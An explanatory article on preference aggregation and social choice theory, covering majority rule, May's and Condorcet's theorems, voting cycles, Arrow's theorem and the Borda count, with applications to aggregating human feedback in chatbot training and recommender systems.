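# Preference aggregation and the limits of majority rule in algorithmic decision-making

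## What is preference aggregation, and when do algorithms do it?

Preference aggregation turns what many people want into one decision that applies to all of them. Elections do this, and so do hiring committees and families choosing where to spend a holiday. Social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured different ways of counting votes. It took its modern mathematical form in 1951 with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow. The field now also applies to software, which makes many decisions of this kind. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on human judgements has to turn those judgements, some of which conflict, into one way of behaving.

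### Alternatives, profiles and rules

An alternative is one of the options a group or system must choose between, such as a candidate, a tax rate, or a possible reply from a chatbot. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings of the alternatives, one per person. Each ranking must compare every pair of alternatives and be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An aggregation rule turns a profile, or other individual inputs, into a collective ranking or choice. The most familiar is majority rule, which chooses whichever of two alternatives more people prefer.

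In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List treats a rule as a table that lists every possible profile, or combination of individual votes, and gives an outcome for each. Three people voting on two alternatives can produce eight profiles, and each profile can result in a win for either side or a tie, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. Most are unreasonable, such as the rule that always picks the side with fewer votes, but a group should still be able to give a reason for the rule it uses.

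Some rules return a full ranking of the alternatives, and others return only a choice, usually a single winner. A ranking shows which alternative won, but as List points out, the winner alone does not generally reveal the ranking, because the losers could be in any order. The kind of rule a system needs depends on its task. For example, a news feed has to put its posts in order, while a car that must brake or swerve only has to select one action.

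In this example, 100 people rank three replies that a chatbot might give to a question about a dangerous hobby. Reply A is frank, reply B is frank but full of warnings, and reply C is a refusal. 51 people rank A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A. Those 49 like the reply with warnings best, and would rather the chatbot refuse than answer without them. The table shows how many people prefer the reply in each row to the reply in each column.

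| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 51 | 0.51 |
| B | 49 | – | 100 | 0.745 |
| C | 49 | 0 | – | 0.245 |

A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 100 to 0. So A is the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes. But B has by far the highest Borda score, shown in the last column. An alternative's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to each of its rivals. This is 0.51 for A, 0.745 for B (the average of 0.49 and 1.00), and 0.245 for C (the average of 0.49 and 0).

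Readers may know the Borda count as a points system. With three alternatives, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. A then gets 102 points, B 149 and C 49, and dividing by the maximum of 200 gives the same scores as before. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the alternative to a randomly drawn one, which may be the same alternative. If drawing the same alternative counts as a tie and all three are equally likely to be drawn, every score moves towards one half and the order stays the same.

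A has the better claim if the group should never adopt one reply when a majority prefers another, but B does if it matters that 49 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Rules can also disagree when the contest is less close than 51 to 49. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters and three alternatives in which three well-known rules each rank a different alternative first.

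Rankings also do not record strength of preference, which is how much someone prefers one alternative to another. Suppose we could score each person's satisfaction from 0 to 10. The 51 might give A a 10, B a 9 and C a 0, while the 49 give B a 10, C a 5 and A a 0. Total satisfaction is then 510 for A and 949 for B. But the 51 might instead give A a 10, B a 1 and C a 0, while the 49 give B a 10, C a 9 and A an 8. The totals are then 902 for A and 541 for B. Both sets of scores fit the same profile, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish between them. People have long disputed whether such totals mean anything. According to List, the standard model of voting treats it as meaningless to claim that one person wants something more than another does. He finds this more plausible for voting than for a planner trying to judge people's welfare.

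### Four steps from people to a decision

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system as a function that takes a query and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer, and returns one output. For a fixed query, the system aggregates these preferences as a voting rule does. Their example is a chatbot that helps school pupils find a university course. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want a prominent place. Many current systems fall outside this description only because they ignore such preferences or cannot take them in, which Bachmann and colleagues compare to an extreme form of dictatorship.

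Other systems aggregate preferences even though nobody set out to hold a vote. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find this across machine learning, in advertising auctions as well as in chatbots. These systems are harder to recognise as voting procedures because people seldom give them a ranking. The system observes people, infers what they want, combines the inferences, and acts on the result. An election requires much less inference because voters state their preferences on the ballot.

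Language models go through these steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that adjusts a model after its initial training. Developers show annotators, who are often paid workers, pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response each annotator picks. They use these picks to fit a reward model, a learned function whose score for a response predicts how much people will like it. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and as the gap grows, the probability of preferring the higher-scoring response approaches 100%. There is no separate step for combining preferences, because fitting one scoring function to everybody's picks at once also settles the conflicts between them. Under ideal conditions,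 the resulting function ranks responses by their Borda scores, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the penalty is weak, even a small gap in score can shift a great deal of probability from one response to another.

When annotators' preferences are used to train a language model, the alternatives are less obvious than in an election. Conitzer and colleagues consider two possible sets of alternatives, all settings of the network's parameters, which no voter could compare, and all possible responses to a prompt. In practice, most developers give annotators a small set of responses, often just two. The options are therefore chosen before anyone votes, often by sampling responses from the model itself.

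A recommender system observes likes, clicks and viewing time. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) presents a simple mathematical model of a platform and its users, in which the system infers each user's tastes from the content that user liked before. It then combines this personal score with a popularity score, which is the same for all users and rises with everyone's likes, and turns the result into probabilities of showing each item. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) takes as its baseline a simpler system that recommends whatever has the highest predicted engagement for the user, based on a noisy estimate of that user's preferences. Whether engagement shows what people want is a separate question. Although each user gets a different feed, recommendations in the first model are partly a collective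 decision, because the popularity score makes what one person sees depend on what strangers liked.

Sometimes a platform makes one decision for everybody. Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to posts, asks volunteers to rate whether a proposed note is helpful, then aggregates their ratings with a rule that deliberately departs from majority rule. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes the model behind it, which splits each rating into several parts: how generous the rater is in general, how closely the rater's outlook matches the note's slant, and how good the note is after accounting for the other two. A note appears if the last part exceeds a threshold. Approval from one large camp mostly counts as a match in outlook, so a note that pleases only the majority can fail.

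The third kind of system keeps the steps separate. It uses learned voter models, each of which predicts one person's preferences, and counts the predictions as that person's vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on donated food. The voters are a few dozen volunteers, employees, and representatives of donors and recipients, and the alternatives are the hundreds of organisations that might receive a donation. Each voter answers a series of pairwise comparisons, from which the system learns to predict that voter's view of new cases. When a donation comes in, the system combines the predicted votes to choose which organisation receives it.

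Even here, the model itself can combine the preferences. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) contrasts applying a voting rule to each person's predicted preferences with a common shortcut, which averages the parameters of all the individual models and uses the resulting model to decide. The voting approach has since been applied to language models. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a separate reward model for each annotator, built from a small set of shared components, and then applies a voting rule to the rankings these models produce.

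### Noise, or a difference in values

Any system that pools conflicting answers relies on an assumption, stated or not, about why people disagree. Suppose annotators judge whether a solution to an equation is correct, and each is independently right 70% of the time. A majority of three is then right about 78% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. Disagreement here is statistical noise, which developers can reduce by collecting more labels or giving more weight to annotators with a good record. An outvoted annotator has no reason to object, since she also wanted the correct label.

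Suppose annotators must decide whether a joke about religion is acceptable. If they apply different standards, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the split but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Weighting annotators by reliability also becomes suspect. If a system judges reliability by how often an annotator agrees with the others, it gives dissenters less influence because they dissent. Whoever picks the final label is deciding whose standard applies to everyone. This is a collective choice, and it needs the same kind of defence as a voting rule.

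Standard RLHF follows the first picture. According to Conitzer and colleagues, its methods assume a true reward function that human preferences reflect "up to noise". This assumption fails for the 100 people above. They split 51 to 49 between A and B, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two replies nearly equal scores, about 0.04 apart. They also split 51 to 49 between A and C, which gives the same gap. The model therefore scores B and C equally and predicts that people will divide evenly between them, but all 100 prefer B. Two groups with different priorities could easily produce these figures, while a single scale of quality with random slips of this sort could not.

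That check works only with all three comparisons. The vote between A and B alone could not distinguish 100 people who hardly care from two camps who care a great deal, a limit that Halpern and colleagues describe for single comparisons in general. Real datasets often contain about that little information. HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, has three annotators per post. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that a two-to-one split in it might reflect a real difference over where offence becomes hate, or just one person misreading the post.

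Not all disagreement between annotators reflects different values. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) overgeneralizes in holding that differences between annotators in preference data express the plurality of human values and are not errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) grant that disagreement is mostly random error when annotators share an understanding of the question, hold stable views and face an undistorted test. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet those conditions, especially where one response is clearly better. They also describe disagreement that reflects neither random error nor different values. Two annotators may disagree because "helpful" means informative to one and comforting to the other, in which case developers should clarify the question before counting the answers. Some annotators may have no view at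 all and pick something because the form requires it.

So the right treatment varies from one question to the next, and often can't be determined from the labels alone. One cautious response is to keep the split. Bachmann and colleagues discuss "soft" labels, which record, say, that 51% chose A and 49% chose B, where a "hard" label would record only A. Soft labels preserve information that a later stage can use, but they also postpone the decision, because the chatbot still has to reply to the question about the dangerous hobby. It can give A, B or C, or choose among them at random with fixed probabilities, but the 100 people may disagree about the probabilities too.

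## Why use majority rule, and where does it fail?

Majority rule has two main formal defences for choices between two alternatives. First, it is the only rule that treats all voters and both alternatives equally while responding to every vote. Second, on questions with a right answer, a large majority is more likely to be correct than any single voter. Both defences rest on theorems whose assumptions fail in many decisions that groups and software make.

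### May's theorem

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. List states them for a group in which everyone votes for one of two alternatives:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote. If two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
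- Neutrality: the rule favours neither alternative. If everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: extra support never hurts. If voters switch to the winning alternative, it still wins, and if the vote was tied, a single switch breaks the tie.

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that the result can depend only on how many people vote for each side. If the sides are equal, switching every vote leaves the numbers unchanged, so the result can't change either. But neutrality requires the switch to reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that whichever side gets ahead wins. A group with an odd number of voters can't split equally, but a similar argument covers it.

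Any other rule violates at least one condition, sometimes for good reason. A platform that deletes a post only when two-thirds of its moderators agree violates neutrality, because keeping the post is the default. List gives the presumption of innocence as an example of a justified default. Community Notes violates anonymity, because the result can change if two raters with different outlooks swap their ratings of a note.

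May's theorem applies only to choices between two alternatives. In that case, the Borda count and counting first choices always give the same result as majority rule, so the theorem supports all three methods equally. With three alternatives, the methods can disagree, as they did for the 100 people in the earlier example. The obvious way to extend majority rule is to hold a separate vote on each pair of alternatives, but the results may not form a ranking, as List and Pettit point out in *Aggregating sets of judgments*.

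### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a program contains a bug. It assumes that voters make their errors independently and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

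Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so it is right 64.8% of the time. The table extends this to larger groups and to voters who don't fit the assumptions.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with a shared blind spot |
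|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

If independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the share who are right in a large group will be close to 60%, so the majority will rarely be wrong. But adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each is right only 40% of the time.

The last column describes voters who tend to get the same questions wrong. On four questions in five, each voter is right 70% of the time. On the rest, something misleads most voters, perhaps a fluent and confident wrong answer, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is therefore right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a majority vote among many such voters gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at about 80% as more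 voters are added.

Majority rule is also less reliable when voters copy their opinions from the same few sources. If 101 voters each follow one of three commentators, and the commentators have nearly equal followings, the majority is right only when at least two commentators are, so the 101 votes are no more reliable than three. Developers who ask one language model the same question 101 times and take the most common answer have the same problem, because the answers share whatever errors the model tends to make.

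List reports two further doubts about the theorem. The philosopher Franz Dietrich has argued that nobody can have evidence for both competence and independence at once, even when both hold. The theorem also assumes that voters report what they think, but they sometimes have reason not to. A juror's vote affects the outcome only when the others are evenly split, and that split may be evidence about the case that outweighs her own impression.

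The theorem also does not apply to questions without a right answer, such as whether the joke about religion is acceptable.

### Condorcet cycles and the order of votes

With three alternatives, majorities can contradict each other. Priya, Tom and Sara are deciding how a chatbot should respond to the question about the dangerous hobby. As before, A is a frank reply, B adds warnings and C is a refusal. Priya ranks A over B over C, and Tom ranks B over C over A. Sara prefers a refusal but finds warnings patronising, so she ranks C over A over B.

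Priya and Sara prefer reply A to B, Priya and Tom prefer B to C, and Tom and Sara prefer C to A. In this Condorcet cycle, every reply loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majorities conflict because each is made up of a different pair of people. Arrow's theorem later extended the problem well beyond majority rule.

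In a cycle among three replies, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the final winner if the group votes on two replies first and then puts the winner of that vote against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

If everyone votes by their true preferences, the reply that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants A can hold it back until the final round. Voters can counter this by voting tactically. Tom, in the first row, likes A least and knows it would beat B in the final round, so he can vote for C in the first round. C then beats B and goes on to beat A. The order of votes still determines the winner, though, and a chair who expects tactical voting can choose the order accordingly.

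Software can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a program works through a list of replies and keeps the current one unless a majority prefers the next. Given these three people's preferences, it will return whichever reply is last on the list.

### More than one dimension

Cycles do not arise if the alternatives lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Suppose three people choose how heavily a chatbot should warn its users, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their favourite levels are 2, 5 and 9. Level 5 beats every other level, because the people at 5 and 9 vote against anything lower and the people at 2 and 5 vote against anything higher. Sara's ranking doesn't fit this pattern, because she puts the middle option last.

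If the three people must also decide how much detail the chatbot gives, each policy is a point on a plane, and their three favourites form the corners of a triangle. When a policy is off the line through two people's favourites, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both, and those two people can outvote the third. No point lies on all three such lines, so every policy loses to some other policy.

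The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, in a typical group with an odd number of voters, a policy can survive a majority vote against every alternative only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters' favourites pair off in exactly opposite directions around it. A slight change in one voter's opinion can upset this balance.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that without such a balance, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. In the triangle example, a chair can reflect the current policy across the line between two people's favourites and propose a policy just short of the mirror image. Both people will prefer it to the current policy because it is slightly closer to both their favourites. By repeating this across each side of the triangle in turn, the chair can move the policy as far out as she likes. Once it is far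 enough from everyone's favourite, all three people will vote for the policy she originally wanted.

Majority rule can also produce a cycle when voters divide a fixed amount. Suppose three equal groups of users vote on how to share 100 places in a feed, and each group wants as many as possible. A split of 50–50–0 loses to 0–60–40, because the second and third groups both gain. The new split loses to 40–0–60, which loses to 50–50–0.

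McKelvey's result assumes that the chair can put any policy to a vote, as often as she likes, and that people vote sincerely each time. But most elections offer a short, fixed list of candidates. The theorem therefore shows how far a series of majority votes can move the outcome, but not how often this happens in practice.

### How common are cycles?

Theorists often estimate how frequently cycles occur by assuming that voters rank the alternatives at random. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which is the subject of work such as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020). The standard assumption, called impartial culture, is that each voter is equally likely to choose any ranking. Three voters can rank three alternatives in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle, so under this assumption the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. It rises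 to about 8.8% in a very large electorate. If instead every possible division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely, the probability is about 6%.

Unlike real electorates, voters under impartial culture have no opinions in common, so no alternative is more popular than another and most votes are close. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examined several large collections of ranked ballots and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections, but in only about 74% of 22,309 online polls. These polls are often small, and those with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Ties are more likely in small groups, so some polls may lack a winner because of ties rather than cycles.

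Both American exceptions were cycles with at least one very narrow margin. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, the three margins were 225, 73 and 15 votes. Three established rules for resolving cycles would have elected Robin Wonsley Worlobah in Minneapolis, but the new rule that Todd and Volić propose would have elected Yusra Arab.

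In two other American elections, the Condorcet winner lost. Both used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. In Alaska's 2022 special election for Congress, this method eliminated Nick Begich first, although a majority preferred him to each of his rivals.

Opinion polls also suggest that cycles are rare in politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. However, *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports one in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they wanted as prime minister.

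How often one alternative beats all the others varies more outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes data from sources such as the Tour de France and Formula 1. Overall, 86% of its elections have such an alternative, but only 37% of those that rank cities do. Ties account for part of the gap, since in another 28% of the city rankings some alternative beats or ties with every other. Cycles may therefore not be as rare when a few people judge many options as when thousands of voters choose between a handful of candidates.

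### Cycles in human feedback

Language model developers often work with few annotators and many possible responses. A cycle in the annotators' preferences is a particular problem for a reward model, because the model gives each response a single score. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of preferences favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores all three equally, so it predicts an even split for each pair.

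*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no votes tie, scores can agree with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. In the paper's model of preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, even with only three annotators. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the original theorem is about a growing number of responses.

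A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Suppose three annotators rank the responses completely at random. Any three responses then have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If we sort 30 responses into ten separate trios, the probability that at least one trio forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses and 100 trios, it is about 99.7%. The probability of a cycle anywhere among the responses is at least this high, since responses from different trios can also form cycles.

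Liu and colleagues extend the result to a less extreme model, the Luce model, in which better responses have larger weights. Each annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those that remain. An annotator therefore has a 75% chance of ranking a response with weight 3 above one with weight 1. All annotators draw independently using the same weights, which must stay between fixed limits however many responses there are.

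This is not a realistic model of people with different values. It has no religious or political camps, and an annotator's ranking of one pair of responses gives no evidence of whether she shares another annotator's outlook. More importantly, the population it describes has no cycles, and a reward model can match its preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear once there are enough annotators, because the response with the larger weight then wins every pairwise vote.

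The guarantee also weakens quickly when responses differ in quality. If the largest weight may be ten times the smallest, the proof guarantees only a 1 in 216 million chance that three annotators produce a cycle among a given trio of responses, and each extra annotator divides this guaranteed minimum by 600. The true probability may be much higher, but the theorem does not show that it is high for a realistic number of responses.

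A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth, the Condorcet winner, beats them all, so a system that only needs the best response can still choose it. But they also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. This result, however, relies on the same model of preferences.

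Dong and colleagues also tested reward models on real data, including joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the models learned to distinguish more responses, they lost less information, but the preferences became harder to fit with a single score. This difficulty doesn't prove that the preferences contain a cycle. A single score also misrepresented the preferences of the 100 people in the earlier example, who had a clear Condorcet winner.

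### What a majority count ignores

Even with two alternatives, where cycles cannot occur, majority rule ignores how strongly people prefer one over the other. If everyone gains the same amount of satisfaction from getting their preferred alternative, majority rule produces the largest total because it satisfies the most people. But people often have unequal stakes. If a navigation app sends traffic down a quiet street, 60 drivers might each gain 1 unit of satisfaction while 10 residents each lose 20. The drivers would win a vote 60 to 10, even though they gain only 60 units in total and the residents lose 200.

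List describes Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's result that weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's stake produces the largest total welfare. This requires a way to compare stakes between people, which a simple vote does not provide. Asking people to report their own stakes gives anyone who wants more influence a reason to exaggerate.

Majority rule also takes no account of who lost earlier votes. If each person is equally likely to favour either alternative, independently of everyone else, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting their way. But people's preferences are often correlated. Suppose 100 people make 100 decisions, and each vote splits 51 to 49, for a total of 4,900 losing votes. If the sides are redrawn at random for each decision, each person can expect to lose about 49 times. If the sides never change, the same 49 people lose all 100 votes and become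 a persistent minority.

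## What does Arrow's theorem rule out?

Majority rule can produce a cycle, but the Borda count can't, because it gives each alternative a number. However, changing the rule can't remove every problem. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more alternatives, every rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking violates at least one of five conditions, all of which look easy to accept. Groups can still make decisions, but they have to give up at least one of the conditions, and each choice has its own drawbacks.

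### The five conditions

In the table, Rᵢ is person i's ranking, f is the rule, and x ≻ᵢ y means person i prefers x to y. Without a subscript, x ≻ y means the collective ranking puts x above y. The conditions follow the modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings |
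| Social ordering | The result ranks all the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking puts it higher. | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ agree on x and y for every i, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ) and f(R₁′, …, Rₙ′) agree on x and y |
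| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's preferences always prevail. | No person j exists such that, for all x and y and every profile, x ≻ⱼ y implies x ≻ y |

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of at least two people ranks at least three alternatives. Any rule that meets the first four therefore has a dictator, someone whose preference between any two alternatives prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

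Three people can rank three alternatives in 2,197 ways if they may declare ties. A rule assigns one of 13 collective rankings to each of these profiles, so the number of possible rules has 2,448 digits. Every one of these rules breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority rule breaks only social ordering, the Borda count breaks only independence, and a rule that always returns the same ranking breaks only weak Pareto.

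### The proof

The standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, for any options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, regardless of what everyone else prefers. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, so some single person must be decisive.

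The first step shows that a group able to decide the ranking of one pair of alternatives can decide the ranking of every pair. Suppose the social ranking puts A above B whenever all members of a group prefer A and everyone else prefers B. Now suppose the members rank A over B over C, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C in either order. A then ranks above B by assumption, and B ranks above C by the Pareto condition, since everyone prefers B to C. By transitivity, A ranks above C. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank A and C. Since the outsiders could rank those two either way, A ranks above C whenever all the group's members prefer A to C. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

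The second step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Of the three people who disagreed about the chatbot's reply, Priya ranks A over B over C, Tom ranks B over C over A, and Sara ranks C over A over B. Suppose Priya and Tom together are decisive. They both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. It either puts A above C or it doesn't.

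- If A is above C, Priya has prevailed against Tom and Sara, who both prefer C to A.
- If A isn't above C, then B, which is above C, must also be above A. Tom has prevailed against Priya and Sara, who both prefer A to B.

In both cases, the group ranking of one pair follows one person's preference against everyone else's. By independence, it does so whenever people divide the same way on that pair, and by the first step, that person's preference then decides every pair.

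The argument also works for larger groups. We can split a decisive group in two and give one part Priya's ranking, the other Tom's, and everyone outside the group Sara's. One of the two parts must be decisive. Repeating the split on that part eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The profile in the second step is a Condorcet cycle. Independence requires a rule to rank each pair of alternatives separately, as majority rule does. Because of the cycle, these pairwise rankings cannot form a consistent overall ranking unless one person decides them all.

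### How the Borda count breaks independence

In the earlier example, 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. B wins the Borda count. But if the developer removes C, the refusal, from the list, A beats B by 51 to 49.

Arrow's condition compares two profiles with the same alternatives, so removing an alternative doesn't test it. Arrow himself didn't keep the two cases separate when he illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the vote. In *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin (2024) suggests treating an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. The 51 already rank C last. If the 49 move C to last place too, their ranking becomes B over A over C, and the points change as follows.

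| | Points when the 49 rank B over C over A | Points when the 49 rank B over A over C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 151 |
| B | 149 | 149 |
| C | 49 | 0 |

A now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A developer who uses the Borda count can therefore determine which of the two frank replies wins by including or leaving out a refusal.

### One dataset and many profiles

A developer who has already collected everyone's rankings may wonder why it matters what the rule would do with a different set. The economist Ian Little raised this objection in 1952. He argued that if tastes changed, we would expect a new collective ranking, but we wouldn't demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way.

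The developer still needs a rule that covers other profiles. She usually chooses a training method before she sees the annotators' answers, and each new prompt produces a new profile. Some answers will be mistakes, so she needs to know whether slightly different answers would have led to a different chatbot. The rule must therefore return a result for many profiles, but it doesn't follow that those results must match in the way independence requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this distinction to the economist Amartya Sen, among others.

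Looking at only one profile doesn't avoid the problem if the developer wants the rule to ignore the content of the alternatives. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence with a form of neutrality, which requires the collective ranking to treat two pairs of alternatives alike if the same people take the same sides on both.

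Of the 100 people, 51 prefer A to both B and C, and the other 49 prefer both B and C to A. Neutrality therefore requires A to beat both other replies, lose to both, or tie with both. If A tied with both, B would tie with C, but everyone prefers B to C. The only collective rankings left are A over B over C and B over C over A, so one group gets its whole ranking and the other gets only the preference for B over C that everyone shares. The Borda count avoids this outcome by putting A between B and C, which violates neutrality.

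This kind of neutrality is easier to give up than it may sound, because it would stop a developer from giving any weight to C being a refusal, or to one policy taking money from the poor and another from the rich.

### Weakening independence

The usual argument for independence is that it protects elections from spoilers. Maskin gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, in which 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Trump wins with the most first choices, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Kasich above Rubio, Kasich would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about Kasich and Trump. Counting first choices therefore violates independence, which looks like a defect in this case.

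Maskin thinks independence prohibits too much, because it also prevents a rule from using evidence about how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Under his weaker condition, the collective ranking of two alternatives may also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. Suppose someone values three replies, A, B and C, at 10, 6 and 0, but we don't know which reply has which value. If she ranks C between A and B, the gap between A and B must be 10. If she ranks C first, the gap is 6, and if she ranks C last, it is 4. So the 49 people who ranked the refusal between B and A probably care more about the choice between A and B than they would if they had ranked the refusal last.

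With this condition in place of independence, Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that also treats all voters and all alternatives equally, responds to added support, and meets two further technical conditions. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in preferences shouldn't have excessive effects. Maskin's result also depends on the other conditions. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), which also deals with Maskin's weaker condition, Gabriel Gendler found a different rule for three alternatives that fails only one of them. That condition says that if several separate groups each produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also win when they vote together.

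The inference about strength assumes that an outsider can't tell the alternatives apart in advance. Maskin defends this assumption by pointing out that societies often adopt a rule before they know what it will have to decide. But a chatbot developer can read the replies and may have generated them. If she adds nine more refusals with slightly different wording, the 49 will have ten replies between B and A instead of one. The Borda count will then treat their preference between B and A as stronger, even though it hasn't changed.

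Maskin's condition also excludes only some spoilers. He defines a spoiler as an option that changes the result when some voters move it from last place to first. Reply C changes the result when 49 people move it from last place to second, and his condition allows this.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently and arrive at Split Cycle, a method that ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle and keeps the others. The majority preferences of the 100 people contain no cycle, so Split Cycle chooses A, while the Borda count chooses B. Weakening independence therefore doesn't settle which of the two replies should be chosen.

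Fairness is another reason to look beyond the two alternatives being compared. Suppose Ann and Bob each have some apples and oranges. The allocation is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. To check this, a planner needs to know how Ann and Bob rank the current allocation against one in which they swap baskets. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has pointed out that, under independence, the planner cannot use this information when comparing the current allocation with a third. He recommends a condition that lets the planner also consider which options each person finds equally good.

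### Restricting preferences

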